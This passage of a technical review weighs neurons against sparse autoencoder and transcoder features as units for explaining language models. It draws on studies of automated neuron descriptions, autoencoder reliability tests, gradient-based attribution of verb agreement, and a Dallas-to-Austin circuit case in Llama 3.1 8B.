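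Reading texts by hand is slow, so researchers began to automate it. In 2023, OpenAI published descriptions of neurons written by GPT-4. In 2024, the research lab Transluce did the same for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, a second model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each description, and the researchers kept the one that gave the best predictions.

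Liu and colleagues argue that a single description blurs a neuron's separate meanings. In their method, GPT-4o first proposes broad explanations of a neuron's most activating texts and splits them into single conditions. An algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and GPT-4o then rewrites one description from each group up to five times, guided by its score. The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that another model predicts from the description. They tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models:

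| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score without rewriting | Score with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The rewriting helps in every layer, but the descriptions are still far from complete. At a correlation of 0.5, they account for only a quarter of the variation in a neuron's activation. The table compares the method only with a version of itself, so it doesn't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one.

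The method probably overcounts the meanings of some neurons. It gave neuron 12085 in layer 5 of the Llama model three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), names of towns with notable institutions, and names of any towns. These are narrower and wider versions of one idea. Liu and colleagues also chose the neurons that were active most often, and these may have more meanings than most neurons.

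### The case for learned features

If the problem is that features share neurons, an obvious remedy is to look for the features themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains why this requires a wider layer: a method with only as many directions as the original layer can't give each feature its own. A sparse autoencoder has many more. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

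$$\hat x = b+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant. A common version learns by minimising

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\lvert z_j\rvert$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive. An autoencoder with three features could learn the directions for arithmetic, French and code in the two-neuron layer above. A researcher could then remove the French feature without affecting the other two.

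Some of the best evidence for learned features comes from transcoders, which use the same idea to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that detects each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most activated the selected transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero.

The selected neurons could nevertheless distinguish texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly (an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect). A neuron can thus carry information about a phrase while responding most strongly to something else, which is another reason not to infer a neuron's meaning from what it predicts well.

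In another example, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, it used three polysemantic neurons and had none just for red. The transcoder combined groups of two to four neurons into features with clearer meanings, including some specific to red.

### What learned features cost and miss

Unlike neurons, autoencoder features require training an autoencoder, which takes a moderate amount of computing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor to train an autoencoder for one layer of a small model. At that rate, all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take about 13 days on one processor.

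The larger problem is that autoencoders lose information. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that publicly available autoencoders explained 69.9% of the variance in the output of a middle feed-forward layer of Gemma 2 2B and 59.4% in Llama 3.1 8B. Any effect of a prompt that lies in the remaining 30 to 40% will not appear in the features.

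The features also depend on how the autoencoder was initialised. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. In a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,000 features had a close counterpart in the other run. Many features without a counterpart still had good descriptions, so a clear description doesn't show that a feature is a basic part of the model's computation.

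The texts used to train an autoencoder may matter too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) raises the concern that a model's activations vary with the kind of text, so concepts learned from one kind may not apply to another. For example, an autoencoder trained on web pages might represent long worked solutions poorly. Chen, Plaat and van Stein trained a separate autoencoder for each prompt, but this makes it a problem to match features between the autoencoders.

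Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover known features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active in each vector. When some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth design recovered 43%. An autoencoder could therefore easily miss a feature that occurs only under an unusual prompt.

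They also trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. These did about as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One feature identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Edits change only the intended fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

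In the last test, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

This result is weaker than the word "random" suggests, because training could still change the directions. Each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, so it could gain a learned component three quarters as large as its random one. With fixed directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training the directions therefore helps, though a moderate adjustment seems enough to reach the usual scores.

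The tests are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using two of them and that the others vary more between repeated runs than the field assumes. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one autoencoder is better than another, or that autoencoders are better than neurons. When Ye and colleagues tested how well a few units identify a concept in Llama 3.1 8B, autoencoder features scored 0.879 and neurons 0.876, but neurons in a copy of the model with random weights still scored 0.837.

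Finally, a learned feature can predict the answer without affecting it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives the average effect of a small edit as

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{T}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

where $H$ is the activation vector, $\Delta(H)$ is the edit, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the direction in which the output rises fastest. If the edit is at right angles to that direction, it has no effect to a first approximation, however well the feature's activation predicts the answer.

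*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an autoencoder can learn a direction that matches a real feature yet fail to activate that direction when the feature is present. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the same edit can have different effects when the prompt is worded differently, sometimes the opposite of what was intended. A study of prompting should therefore test an edit under every prompt it compares.

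### Tracing one answer through neurons

Learned features need as much causal testing as neurons do, and they may not even give smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues also tried autoencoder features when searching for small sets of units that preserve the choice between singular and plural verbs. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the next word should be "have", not "has".

Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take too long, so they estimated all the effects at once from gradients. Ordinary gradients can be unreliable in a deep network because they describe only very small changes. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which calculates gradients in a simplified copy of the model. For each sentence, the copy keeps the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's gate fixed at their normal values. The score of neuron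 $j$ is

$$s_j=(a_j-a'_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is its activation on the sentence, $a'_j$ is its activation on a version with the opposite grammatical number ("The secretary near the cars"), and $m$ is the correct verb's lead over the wrong one in logits. They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested the highest-scoring ones in the original model on 40 new pairs.

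In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to preserve nearly all of the verb's lead, and holding them at their averages removed nearly all of it. Matching this result with autoencoder features took about as many features. With an older gradient method, it had taken somewhat fewer features than neurons, so part of the features' apparent advantage came from how researchers had scored the neurons.

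Prompting studies could use the same score, with $a_j$ from the chain-of-thought prompt and $a'_j$ from the direct one. Unlike direct attribution, this score includes a neuron's effects through later layers. But because the simplified copy holds attention weights fixed, the ranking leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing where later layers attend. Replacing the selected activations in the original model would include that effect, though neurons that work mainly this way might never be selected.

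### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also repeated a case study that Anthropic had done with learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. After they removed 12 neurons that were always active, the tracing gave 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in the earlier study.

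They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that a few neurons can control an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence that the circuit as a whole is understandable, because the named groups contain only 9% of the traced neurons, and the researchers chose those neurons for their descriptions. Even some of the chosen descriptions fit their groups loosely. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Multiplying an activation by −4 also pushes it far outside its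 usual range, so the result doesn't show how much the neuron normally contributes.

The verb circuit shows even more clearly that the causal evidence can be good when the labels are poor. Arora and colleagues read the texts behind some of its most important neurons and compared their own interpretation with the automatic descriptions:

| Neuron | Automatic description | Interpretation by hand |
|---|---|---|
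| Layer 17, 4140, positive | Words for qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |
| Layer 19, 12056, negative | References to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English |
| Layer 30, 11158, positive | "It" and "may" | The English pronoun "it" |

It would be hard to guess from the automatic descriptions that these neurons affect verb agreement without already knowing it. The manual interpretations make more sense, but the researchers knew the task when they read the texts, which may have made singular and plural patterns easier to see. In a fairer test, people who don't know the task would describe the neurons, and researchers would then check whether those descriptions predict activations on new sentences.

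### Neurons inside the learned features

Neurons and learned features may not be as different as the debate makes them seem. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, neuron features made up 5.9% of the transcoder's features but 57.9% of its feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%.

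This helps explain an apparent conflict with Ye and colleagues, who found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons. But the features that do have one are active much more often.

The neuron features were also more reliable than the others. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with 32,000 features twice on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 features appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. They then compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input. The whole transcoder scored only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored 0.05. These other features therefore seem to explain little of how the layer computes its output, even if many of them have clear meanings.

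In another test, the researchers kept only the largest activations in each layer. The neurons did badly on their own, but with a trained linear correction to each layer's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders. This was true even though the transcoders reconstructed the layer outputs more accurately.

These results support using neurons as the unit of explanation mainly in later layers and at high activations. Neuron features were rare in early layers, and Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only models without instruction training. They recommend treating a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as two units, because different input directions produce them. If changing the prompt moves a neuron's activation from −3 to 3, the neuron may have lost one meaning and gained another, which a single label would hide.

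### Separate evidence for labels and causes

A small set of neurons can be enough to trace one output even if every neuron in it is polysemantic. Suppose researchers use the two-neuron layer only on maths problems without French or code. Neuron A then carries information only about arithmetic, so a causal test on these problems will give a clean result. The neuron would still respond to its other features, but these problems don't contain them.

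Comparing prompts can bring those other meanings back. If one prompt asks for a bare number and another asks for a solution in Python, neuron A responds to the code as well as the arithmetic. Activation replacement would then undo both responses. It would correctly measure how much the change in the neuron matters, but we couldn't tell from the result whether arithmetic or code was responsible.

Comparing several minimally different prompts can help show what a neuron responds to. The researchers could keep the code and change the problem, then keep the problem and change the code to plain English. A neuron that looks meaningless on one prompt may follow a single difference across the set. But the researchers should not choose neurons only for their large effect on the answer, because any ranking by change times gradient will put influential neurons at the top even if they share no understandable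 role.

Researchers need to test a neuron's label separately from the neuron's effect on accuracy. They could write the label from one set of texts, including some that produce moderate positive and negative activations, and then use it to predict the neuron's activations on new prompts. Rai and Yao's vocabulary projections suggest which words a neuron promotes, but they don't predict when it will activate. If the label predicts the activations but replacing them has no effect on accuracy, the neuron doesn't explain the prompt's advantage. Researchers might also find that replacing 200 neurons removes the advantage, but that no label predicts those neurons' activations. They would then have located part of the cause without knowing what it represents.
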